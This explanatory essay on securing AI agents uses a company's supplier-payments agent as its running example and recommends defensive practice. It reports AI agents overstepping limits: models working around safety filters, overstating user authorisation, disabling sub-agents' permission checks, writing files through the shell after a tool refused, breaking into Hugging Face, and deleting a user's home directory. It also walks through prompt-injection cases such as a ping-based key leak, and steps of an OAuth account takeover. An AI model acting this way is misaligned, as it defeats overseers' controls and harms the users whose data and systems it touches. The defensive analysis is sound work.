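Using different mechanisms therefore limits the damage from some programming mistakes, though not all, since separate programmers often make the same ones. It can also bring back inconsistency in how the policy is enforced. If the policy leaves a daily payment limit blank, one program might treat the blank as zero and another as unlimited.

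The Microsoft intrusion is evidence against part of this compromise. Microsoft used several software libraries to check tokens, and the board found that this variety made it harder to apply the rules uniformly and slowed the repair. The board recommends common libraries and narrower keys, such as one for each customer. Amazon and Oracle already gave customers separate keys. So the board would share more of the mechanism and less of the identity system. To follow this advice, the company could use one well-tested library to check tokens and have its login service sign each program's tokens with a different key. A thief who stole the reporting tool's key then couldn't use it to approve a new account number.

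Neither arrangement protects against a wrong rule. Suppose the managers decide that one employee acting alone may change the account number of any supplier paid less than $1,000 a month, but somebody enters the limit as $100,000. Every route applies the wrong limit, so a nightly comparison of the routes finds no difference. A proof that the software follows its rules remains valid. A staged release probably won't reveal the mistake either, because the mistake locks nobody out. When the database had its own copy of the rule, it would still have required a second employee despite a typing error in the payments application's copy.

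The company can restore some of that protection with a few crude checks set outside the shared policy, such as the database's hourly maximum and a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to a new account. The administrator who edits the policy should not also control these checks, because one stolen password would then defeat them all.

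## The security layers around an AI agent

The hidden sentence in the invoice succeeded because the agent's update tool bypassed the rule about a second employee. Suppose the company rebuilds the agent with every common kind of safeguard. The model's developer has trained it to resist planted instructions, and the company starts each task with its own instructions, such as "never change an account number without approval". Filters screen what the agent reads and writes. The company limits the tools the agent can call, sends some actions to a person for approval, and gives the agent its own account. The agent runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer with access only to chosen files and programs. It can connect to only a few network addresses, and a log records its actions.

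| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop or reveal | Does it depend on the agent's model behaving well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | All the text the model reads | Planted instructions that the model recognises | Yes |
| System instructions | Nothing, since the model has to apply them | Mistakes by a model that follows them | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Text on its way in or out | Suspicious wording, or bank details in an email | No, but a filter may use a similar model |
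| Tool permissions | The tool's name and arguments | Forbidden tools or values | No |
| Human approval | The action as the screen describes it | Changes that a person can see are wrong | Not if ordinary software decides when to ask and what to show |
| Identity and credentials | Which agent is calling, and for whom | Calls beyond that agent's rights | No |
| Sandbox | Files and programs | Access to anything outside it | No |
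| Network limits | Addresses and amounts of data | Connections to unknown servers | No |
| Logs | The actions that the company records | Can reveal an attack but not stop it | Not if the agent can't edit them |

If the supplier agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer rights than the clerk, and an auditor can tell their actions apart. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA and five partner agencies published in May, describes an attack on a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's rights. No alarm goes off, because the log attributes these actions to a trusted agent. The agent is a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of somebody who lacks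 them.

In another of the agencies' examples, an agent installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because it can write to any file. The agencies therefore recommend giving agents no write access to logs.

### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson's reference monitor had to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The table applies those requirements to typical versions of the nine layers.

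| Layer | Checks every access | Tamper-proof | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | No | No, planted text can steer the result | No |
| System instructions | No | No | No |
| Filters | Only text that passes through them | If they run outside the agent | Only with simple, fixed rules |
| Tool permissions | If no tool has another way to the data | If the agent can't edit them | If the rules and the code are short |
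| Human approval | Only the actions sent for approval | No, an agent can mislead a person | No |
| Identity and credentials | If every service demands them | If the agent can't obtain other keys | Often |
| Sandbox | Yes, for files and programs | If it has no exploitable flaw | If it is simple |
| Network limits | If they also cover shared services | If the agent can't change them | If they are simple |
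| Logs | No, they only record | If the agent can't write to them | Often |

The instruction "never change an account number without approval" meets none of the requirements. The model may consider it when choosing a tool call, but nothing then intercepts the call and checks it against the instruction.

The instruction isn't tamper-proof either. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that only the model enforces such guidance, so later text can override it. All four of the popular agents they studied, which run on users' own computers, put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. The instruction is only seven words long, but its effect depends on the whole model, which nobody knows how to verify.

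Tool permission checks can have a similar weakness if they run in the wrong place. Pirch and colleagues found that, in all four agents, the code controlling file access ran with the same privileges as the code processing input. An attacker who took over the input code might therefore be able to change the file checks too.

A sandbox can meet all three requirements. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file, programs inside the sandbox can't change its rules, and a small kernel such as seL4 can be formally verified. But real sandboxes have flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an outside test in which the model exploited a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

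Because of the semantic gap, even a flawless sandbox would let a false account number through. It can detect only that a permitted program is using a permitted connection. The sandbox is there to ensure that the agent can reach the supplier file only through the update tool, where a check can apply the rule about a second employee.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security should never depend solely on the model's behaviour. The paper makes no assumptions about the model and calls for rules that hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can add to its permissions. For example, security has worked if the agent tries to email bank details to a stranger and a monitor blocks the email.

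The trusted computing base then consists of the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. The paper treats the model as a possible attacker, so these parts have to withstand any request the model makes, as an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program.

To support this position, the paper analyses eleven attacks on real products using five principles. Least privilege and complete mediation are familiar from earlier systems, and tamper resistance is Anderson's second requirement. *Secure information flow* means that secrets must not reach anywhere unauthorised to have them, even indirectly, and untrusted data must not influence trusted parts. The *human weak link* principle means that a design must account for mistakes by users, administrators and programmers. The paper's summary and case descriptions differ for three attacks, so the table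 combines the two.

| Target | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden prompt made it put private data into a link | Least privilege, mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent | A web page made it put its file system online | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin again | Planted text made it send secret keys to an attacker | Least privilege, information flow |
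| ChatGPT's memory | Planted "memories" sent later conversations to an attacker | Least privilege, tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp, a coding agent | It edited its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to the theft of a login token | Mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools | A model's output contained codes that took control of the terminal | Mediation, information flow |
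| ChatGPT Operator | It copied personal data from one site to an attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | A planted work ticket made it leak credentials | Least privilege, mediation, tamper resistance, information flow |
| Claude Code | It leaked a secret through a network command | Least privilege, information flow |
| A computer-use agent | A web page tricked it into running a command | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

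In the Claude Code attack, a small exception defeated human approval. The agent had to ask the user before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. To find that computer, ping first looks up its name. A hidden instruction told the agent to read a secret key and include it in the name, so the lookup carried the key to a server run by the attacker.

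All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, and seven violated least privilege. But all eleven were successful attacks, and ten come from the blog of one security researcher, J. Rehberger. They show that old principles describe new failures well, but they don't show how common each failure is or how many attacks the principles would stop in practice.

Some of the remedies are simple. The Amp attack would have failed if Amp had been unable to edit its own settings. Secure information flow, the principle that all eleven attacks violated, is much harder. Nobody can yet enforce it precisely around a language model, because the model mixes everything it reads. Suppose the supplier agent reads a stranger's email and then a supplier's record. Nobody can reliably tell which of the two influenced a given sentence in its reply, so a cautious system has to label the whole reply both secret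 and untrusted. After a few such steps, nearly everything has every label, and the company has to block most of the agent's work or make exceptions.

### How agents differ from ordinary software

An Android app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance from a list. An agent receives its tasks in everyday language. The clerk's instruction to "sort out the Hansen invoice" could mean checking a total, emailing the supplier or entering a new account number, and no developer has written a policy for that instruction.

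The right permissions also change with the task. The clerk may ask the agent to summarise unpaid invoices, which requires only read access, and a few minutes later ask it to propose a new account number. If the agent has both permissions all day, an instruction hidden in an invoice can make it propose a new account number while it is summarising.

The company could ask another language model to work out the permissions for each task, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this would make the trusted part as unpredictable as the model it controls. The paper instead proposes that software translate the clerk's sentence into a formal policy and check the translation. Ideally, the policy would permit the same actions as the sentence in every situation the agent could reach. But everyday language is ambiguous, so any automatic check can establish this only with some probability.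 Making such a check reliable enough is an open problem.

There is also no fixed list of actions to permit or forbid. An agent can combine tools as it goes and visit any web address its network allows. A rule against emailing bank details won't stop it from putting them into a web address it visits. Many agents also use *skills*, written descriptions of how to do a job. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill isn't a program and can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and what the agent has just read. Approving a skill therefore doesn't mean approving a known series of actions.

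Agents often have to follow instructions they find while working, such as those on a web page that explains how to use a booking service. Web browsers similarly run code from websites, but a browser can usually identify which site the code came from and restrict it accordingly. An agent's model has no equally reliable way to identify the source of an instruction.

### The case for relying on the model

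Training has made agents much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

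OpenAI's figures from October are also high. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, such as the hidden sentence in the invoice.

A trained model can also judge things that no fixed rule captures. It may notice that an invoice charges for work the company never ordered, or that a supplier's email doesn't sound like earlier ones. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what is sensitive in the circumstances, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that formal policy languages can't express this.

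Outside controls also make agents less useful. If the company never lets text from outside influence a supplier's record, the agent can't propose a genuine new account number that a supplier has emailed. If a person has to approve every web page the agent opens, that person may lack the patience or knowledge to judge each one. The paper acknowledges that the controls take engineering work and make agents slower and less useful, but it doesn't measure these effects.

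These are good reasons to use a well-trained model, but they don't justify relying on it alone. The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the setting. In Anthropic's February tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures come from a different test and can't be compared directly with those for Opus 5, but they show that a perfect score in one setting may not carry over to another.

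PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its tests are closer to how a company would use an agent than a short browser scenario is.

Small failure rates also matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each indirect attack on GPT-6 Sol has a 2.87% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Even if no attack succeeds in 129 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence and assuming the scenarios are a random sample of attacks.

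The model may also break a rule when no attacker is involved. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. It did these things to complete the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Training reduces such behaviour, but a permission check that the model can't switch off works regardless of why the model tries to break the rule.

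Sceptics also argue that a capable enough model will break out of any outside control. In the OpenAI incident involving a shared package service, agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without direction from an outside attacker. The paper traces this to specific gaps. The service made requests for the agents without checking them, let supposedly isolated agents exchange messages, and gave them more network access than they needed to fetch packages. The paper is right that these gaps don't prove containment impossible. But finding every gap in a large system is difficult, and containment is easier when the model rarely looks for them.

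The company benefits from having both a model that resists malicious invoices and an employee who approves changes. Suppose 1,000 malicious invoices arrive in a year and 2.87% of them steer the agent. If the agent could change account numbers without approval, about 29 false numbers would enter the file. If an employee must approve every change, and independently misses one false number in ten, about three get through. If the model followed every malicious invoice, the same employee would miss about 100.

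### Advice from Microsoft and six agencies

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* sorts safeguards into four layers. The *model layer* covers training. The *safety system layer* contains filters, monitoring and logs. The *application layer* contains tools, permissions and approvals. The *positioning layer* covers explaining to users what the system can and can't do. Telling users this doesn't stop an attack, but it may help them notice one.

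Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is the only one an agent's builders fully control. The six agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, without singling out a layer.

| Subject | Microsoft | The six agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Start with none, and end them with the task | Grant the minimum, and check each request at a central decision point |
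| Human approval | Code decides when to ask | Designers or operators decide when to ask |
| Identity | Each agent has its own, separate from the user's | Each agent has its own keys and an entry in a trusted register |
| Dividing the work | Several agents with narrow jobs | Separate agents, with controls on what they pass to each other |
| Isolation | Separate permissions for each agent | Sandboxes, and separate areas for high-risk agents |

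Both agree that the model must not decide when it needs approval. Microsoft explains that a malicious prompt could otherwise make the model skip the review meant to catch such manipulation. For the supplier agent, software should send every new account number to a second employee, however likely the model rates it to be genuine.

The agencies also recommend some layers that depend on models, such as a second agent that checks new tasks against the policy and groups of agents that check each other's work. These could catch ordinary errors, but if all the agents use the same model, one well-written invoice may fool them all. Neither Microsoft nor the agencies measure how much protection any of their recommended layers gives.

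They differ most on which jobs an agent should have. Microsoft wants organisations to feel confident running autonomous agents within firm limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A company that followed that advice strictly wouldn't let an agent read its suppliers' bank details, let alone change them. It could still have the agent compare the items and totals on invoices with its orders, and leave the account numbers to the clerk.

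## Where an agent's checks disagree in practice

Suppose the company lets its agent work only inside a folder of invoices. The agent's file tool enforces this limit by refusing to open or change anything outside the folder. But the agent also has a shell tool, which runs any command the clerk could type. If the agent uses a shell command to overwrite a file in the payments folder, the limit doesn't apply, because only the file tool checks it.

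In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues found this gap when they tested three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, normally reserved for the core of the operating system. The title means that an agent acts, by default, with all the rights of the person using it.

### Agents compared with operating systems

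An agent manages files, programs and network connections, as an operating system does. Li and colleagues therefore took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature.

| Counterpart in agents | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched | 11 | A sandbox around the whole agent |
| Present, but with unreliable protection | 26 | A path check in one tool that another tool avoids |
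| Present, but works differently | 14 | An activity log that the agent writes itself |
| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |

Most of the 65 missing mechanisms are protections, but the list also includes debuggers and crash reports, whose absence doesn't help an attacker. The count is therefore not the number of ways to break in. It also doesn't measure how well the company confines the agent from outside, since a strict sandbox around the agent adds no mechanism inside it.

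Most of these verdicts are based on documentation and reasoning, but Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in experiments. Sixteen behaved as expected, and seven needed a more precise description. The other two had seemed to be missing but existed in an unreliable form.

### A limit that binds only one tool

The researchers ran thirteen experiments in fresh containers without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed whether the product would block an action regardless of the model's choices. In others, a real model chose the tool calls, usually in five runs per test. All three products used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. An outcome seen in all five runs could still have a true rate as low as 57%, so these runs are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

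Each product has three permission modes: default, edits and bypass, which is the least restrictive. One experiment was an attempt to write a file outside the agent's working folder.

| Mode and tool | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default and edits modes | Asks the user for approval | Operating-system sandbox | File tool checks the path |
| Bypass mode, file tool | Writes the file | Writes the file | Refuses |
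| Bypass mode, shell | Writes the file | Writes the file | Writes the file |

Gemini CLI had the strictest file tool, but that tool's limit did not apply to shell commands. The file tool checks each path it receives and rejects any that lead outside the working folder. The shell tool runs a command as a new program, and the operating system lets that program open a file outside the folder because it runs with the user's rights. Of the four kinds of disagreement, this is a route without a check. Codex CLI's sandbox differs in that the operating system enforces its limit on the running program, not inside one tool.

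Checking the text of shell commands wouldn't reliably close the gap. Li and colleagues point out that a rule against the usual delete command misses a one-line Python program that deletes the same file.

In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell. In four of them, it did so after its file tool had blocked the write. The researchers had asked for the file, so the result shows that an agent may work around a block to finish its task, but not how often an attacker's hidden instruction would lead it to do the same.

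Network access had the same fault. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have tools for fetching web pages that check the address first, but in all three products a shell command could reach an internal server. When the researchers asked a real model to fetch a page from that server, Codex CLI's agent, which has no fetch tool, used the shell and reached the server in all five runs. Gemini CLI's agent reached it in one of five, and Claude Code's agent never tried to.

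OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 through a shared package service, which was another route without a check. The agents also entered the systems of other companies' customers, according to OpenAI's account as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Stopped tasks, forged records and old copies

Other experiments by Li and colleagues found faults in what agents remember and control.

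| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a forged record from a saved session | Accepts it as the user's message | Accepts it as the user's message | Accepts it as the user's message | Route without a check |
| Stop a background task | Reports success, but the program keeps running | Stops it | Has no stop tool | Different readings |
| Forge the sender of a helper agent's report | Rewrites the forgery | Can't distinguish it from a real label | Makes it recognisable as quoted text | Different readings |
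| Overwrite a file that has changed since the agent read it | Its file tool refuses | Overwrites the newer version | Overwrites the newer version | Outdated decision |

A user's instructions normally arrive through the prompt, but they can also come from a saved session. All three products loaded a forged record from the session file without checking who had written it, in all eight runs of each. An attacker would first need to be able to change the user's files, but in bypass mode, Claude Code's and Codex CLI's agents could rewrite their own session records. An agent misled by a malicious invoice on Monday could therefore add an instruction in the clerk's name that the product would load on Tuesday.

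The stop failed because the task number referred to a wrapper, a small program that starts the real one. Claude Code removed the task from its list while the operating system kept running the real program. A clerk who tried to stop a suspicious export might see it disappear from the screen while it was still copying supplier records.

For the forged sender, the researchers checked only whether the false label looked real, not whether the agent that received it behaved differently.

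The model's behaviour often made up for the missing check on changed files. In scripted runs, the products overwrote newer changes as the table shows, and a shell command did so in all three products. But in all 99 valid runs with a real model, the newer change survived because the model reread the file or only added to it. A company that relies on this behaviour could lose that protection when it changes models.

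Agents often hand part of a task to *sub-agents*, which are other agents that they start themselves. Li and colleagues tested all nine combinations of product and mode five times each. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder exactly when its parent could. Parent and sub-agent follow the same rule, so their checks agree, but this goes against least privilege because a sub-agent that only has to read one invoice gets all its parent's rights.

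Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model review the agent's actions. The researchers simulated five faults in each reviewer: a garbled reply, an empty one, an error message, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. Both products failed closed, blocking the action in all ten cases, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

A reviewer that works normally could still be fooled. Both reviewers read the text of the proposed action, and Codex CLI's also reads the agent's reasons for it. If an agent described a harmful command as routine maintenance, the reviewer might approve it based on the description while the computer ran the command itself, which would be another case of different readings. Li and colleagues did not try to mislead the reviewers, but they found that Claude Code's reviewer refused one of 15 harmless actions and told the agent it could try another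 tool, which is risky because the other tool may have no check.

None of the thirteen experiments measured how often attacks succeed or what they cost the victims.

### Tool servers without a login

The company's agent may also use tools on other organisations' computers, through MCP servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, contacted each one, and found 7,973 live servers (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, so anyone could call them.

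Later papers repeat the figure. For example, Wei and Xiong (2026) cite it in *Access Control for Agentic AI* as evidence that authorization has fallen behind the spread of agents, but it comes from Zhou and colleagues' scan, not a second measurement.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues randomly selected and examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% is not the share of servers that leak secrets. But one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers warned the owner and did not report any theft.

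Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, a login standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it the password. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common, in 114 servers, could let an attacker take over an account in four steps:

1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes.
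2. The attacker sends the clerk a link to the server's real approval page.
3. The clerk approves the request, and the server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the clerk's account.

The missing check is on the address in the first step. Twelve servers had a different fault, unequal rules. Each stood between the user's program and another online service, so it handled two logins in a row. It required proof that the program collecting the code was the one that had requested it, but only on the first login. Seven servers acted on outdated decisions, because they sent the return address in a message through the user's browser and did not detect whether anyone had changed it.

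Zhou and colleagues give the total as 325 flaws, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335. Their choice of servers matters more than this discrepancy. They tested only servers where programs can register automatically, the feature behind the most common flaw. They also excluded 316 servers that they could not test because of strict company access controls, and those may be better protected. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore applies only to the 119 servers tested, not to all 2,428. The researchers did not take over real users' accounts, so they identified flaws that could allow theft but did not document any actual thefts.

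A second scan shows how much such percentages depend on the sample. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July lacked OAuth. This figure isn't directly comparable with 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. By Padilla's measure, the figure for Zhou and colleagues' servers would be about 70%. Padilla also left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which makes the rest look more open. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, exposed tools without requiring any credentials. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared. A company would learn more from testing the few servers its own agent uses than from these percentages.

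### When every step is allowed

An agent can exceed its task without breaking any tool's rules. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this *authorization drift* in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times in a calendar, without reading related messages or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the user's email for background, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Each call passes its check because the assistant has standing permission to use all three tools, but the sequence goes well beyond the task.

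This is a case of different rules for the same act, because the email tool's permissions allow the search but the user's request does not. Wei and Xiong describe how a narrow rule can become broader as it passes through a system. An instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending email, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so nothing checks that the recipient is Alice. Limits on individual agents don't necessarily limit the whole task either, since two agents allowed one purchase each can make two in total.

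In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure, in which the user's restriction gets lost as agents pass work to each other. Their benchmark contains 600 simulated office tasks, none involving an attacker. In one task, which resembles the company's, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approves. The tool that issues payments is available throughout. The table gives averages for five models.

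| How the agents are organised | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took an action the user had reserved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Several agents as equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors directing other agents | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Teams with supervisors got more work done but were far more likely to do something the user had reserved. This happened in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The lead agent dropped more than seven in ten of the lost restrictions at the first handoff, when it restated the task for the others. The agent that carried out the work could then have a payment tool and no instruction against using it. Teams with more levels also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't show that depth alone caused the increase.

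Mixed teams took reserved actions most often. When GPT-5.6 Sol both supervised and did the work, agents took them in 1.0% of tasks. The average was 9.4% with the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in every role, and 24.9% with Sol supervising and Nano doing the work. Sol often left out the restriction when it passed on a task, but seldom took a reserved action when it did the work itself, so a company that tested only Sol would miss this problem.

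These percentages come from simulated tasks and don't measure how often agents cause losses in real use. Xu and colleagues cite a real case from July 2026, in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

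In September, Zhang and colleagues described a program they built to catch drift. It starts from a machine-readable statement of what the task allows and checks each tool call before it runs. The call must use data that the task covers or that an earlier approved step produced, and it can't widen the permissions carried forward from that step. The program relies on facts recorded by the software around the agent and ignores the model's explanation of why a call is justified. If the program blocks a step, later steps can't build on that step.

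The researchers first tested the new checker on 1,248 constructed sequences, 1,008 of which needed to be blocked. It caught all 1,008, while the best simpler method, which combined a list of approved tools with a record of the data already used, missed 509. But the researchers had derived the right answers from the same rules the checker applies, so this result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification.

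A harder test used 300 plans written by a language model given no information about the checker. The checker stopped 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached, or 92.8%, compared with 68.8% for the simpler method. Zhang and colleagues counted only steps where the right answer was clear from the tool call, so ambiguous requests may be harder to judge. They did not measure how often drift occurs in real use.

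The checker also depends on someone stating the task's limits correctly, because it doesn't work them out from the clerk's request. And it blocks any step that combines the results of two earlier steps. If the company's agent read an invoice in one step and the matching order in another, the checker would stop it from comparing them.

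## Shared enforcement for an agent's tools

On Tuesday morning the clerk asks the agent to enter the week's invoices. In one of the emails, a fraudster posing as a supplier called Hansen announces a change of bank and gives a new account number. The agent treats the announcement as part of its task and calls the update tool with Hansen's supplier number and the fraudster's account number.

### One tool call and five checks

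If each layer has its own rules, the call can pass all of them:

1. **Identity.** The agent works in the clerk's login session, so the tool server treats the call as the clerk's.
2. **Decision.** The agent's settings list the tools it may use, and the update tool is on the list.
3. **Approval.** The agent's software asks the clerk before it uses a new tool. The clerk chose "Always allow" last month, when the agent was correcting suppliers' postal addresses.
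4. **Database permission.** The update tool uses the payments application's account, which may update the supplier table.
5. **Sandbox.** The sandbox allows connections to the database server because the update tool needs one.

Every layer followed its own rules. The managers wanted a second employee to approve each new number. The approval step looks similar, but in that step the clerk approved a tool.

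Suppose the company keeps the five layers but bases them on one policy:

1. **Identity.** The agent has its own account, and its token names both the agent and the clerk it is working for.
2. **Decision.** The update tool asks the company's decision service whether this agent, acting for this clerk, may change Hansen's account number. The payments application would get the same answer, which is that a second employee must approve first.
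3. **Approval.** Ordinary software holds the change and shows a colleague the old number, the new number and the email. The colleague phones Hansen on the number already on file, learns that its bank hasn't changed, and rejects the request. If the colleague had approved it, the decision service would have signed an approval valid only for that supplier and that number.
4. **Database permission.** The database rejects any new account number that arrives without a matching signed approval.
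5. **Sandbox.** The agent can connect to the tool server but not to the database, so it can't use a shell command to go around the tool.

The layers still do different jobs, but only the decision service contains the rule about a second employee. The fraudster now has to deceive the colleague as well as the agent. If the colleague approves without phoning, the database will accept the false number, because its check relies on the same approval.

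### A standard way to ask, and a way to identify the agent

The payments application and the update tool may come from different suppliers and request access decisions in different ways. AuthZEN's Authorization API gives them a common format. According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, a request describes the subject, resource, action and any relevant context. The decision service returns "allow" or "deny" and can add details, for example that the user needs a stronger login or that the application should hide certain fields.

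The OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, announced in January that its members had approved version 1.0 of the Authorization API as a final specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026)). It standardises the exchange between decision points and enforcement points but leaves the policy to each organisation. Programs can still fail to request a decision, fail to enforce it, or omit a fact it depends on, such as who entered a change.

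The subject of such a request may be an agent, and organisations have no settled way of identifying one. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on the comments, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades.

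By mid-November the project had not begun its demonstration. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the status as soliciting comments. ("SI", short for "Super Intelligence", is the page's term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the comments and was asking whether a demonstration or some other product would be most useful. So in late 2026 the company can adopt a finished standard for requesting decisions, but it has to design the agent's identity without a worked example from NIST.

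### Gateways in front of the tools

A tool gateway sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one called AgentCore Gateway, with a rules engine called AgentCore Policy. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes how they handle a call:

1. The agent sends the call with a token from the company's login service, and the gateway rejects programs the company hasn't approved.
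2. The rules engine applies the company's policies, written in Cedar. They can refer to the user's role, the tool's arguments and the time of day.
3. If the engine allows the call, the gateway contacts the tool with a separate credential that it stores for that tool.
4. For tools that change data, send email or move money, AWS recommends a workflow that pauses until a person approves and passes the request to somebody else if nobody answers in time.

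The company could write a Cedar rule that forbids any change to an account number without a second employee's approval, and the gateway would check every call it receives against that rule. AWS gives no figures for attacks stopped, delay added or legitimate calls refused.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that was still in public preview in April 2026. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent sees them, checks each call against fixed rules, and inspects the tool's output. Microsoft reports that checking a call against a typical rule set takes less than a millisecond. When Microsoft tested an agent that had only written safety instructions, 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios succeeded. This result supports having a check outside the model, but it doesn't measure how well the toolkit works.

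A third gateway, Aegis, has more complete figures. It modifies the software libraries through which an agent calls its model (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026, *AEGIS*). When the model requests a tool, Aegis pauses the agent and extracts all the text from the arguments. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks and then applies the organisation's rules. It can allow the call, block it, or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

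Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition, which also appears in a common attack. At that rate, an agent that makes 40 calls a day would trigger about one false alarm every two days. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Both are small compared with the second or more a model usually needs to respond.

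The perfect score is less informative, because Yuan and colleagues assembled the suite from known techniques. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Aegis's patterns wouldn't catch the fraudster's request, which contains only a supplier number and an account number, so the company would have to write a rule for that tool.

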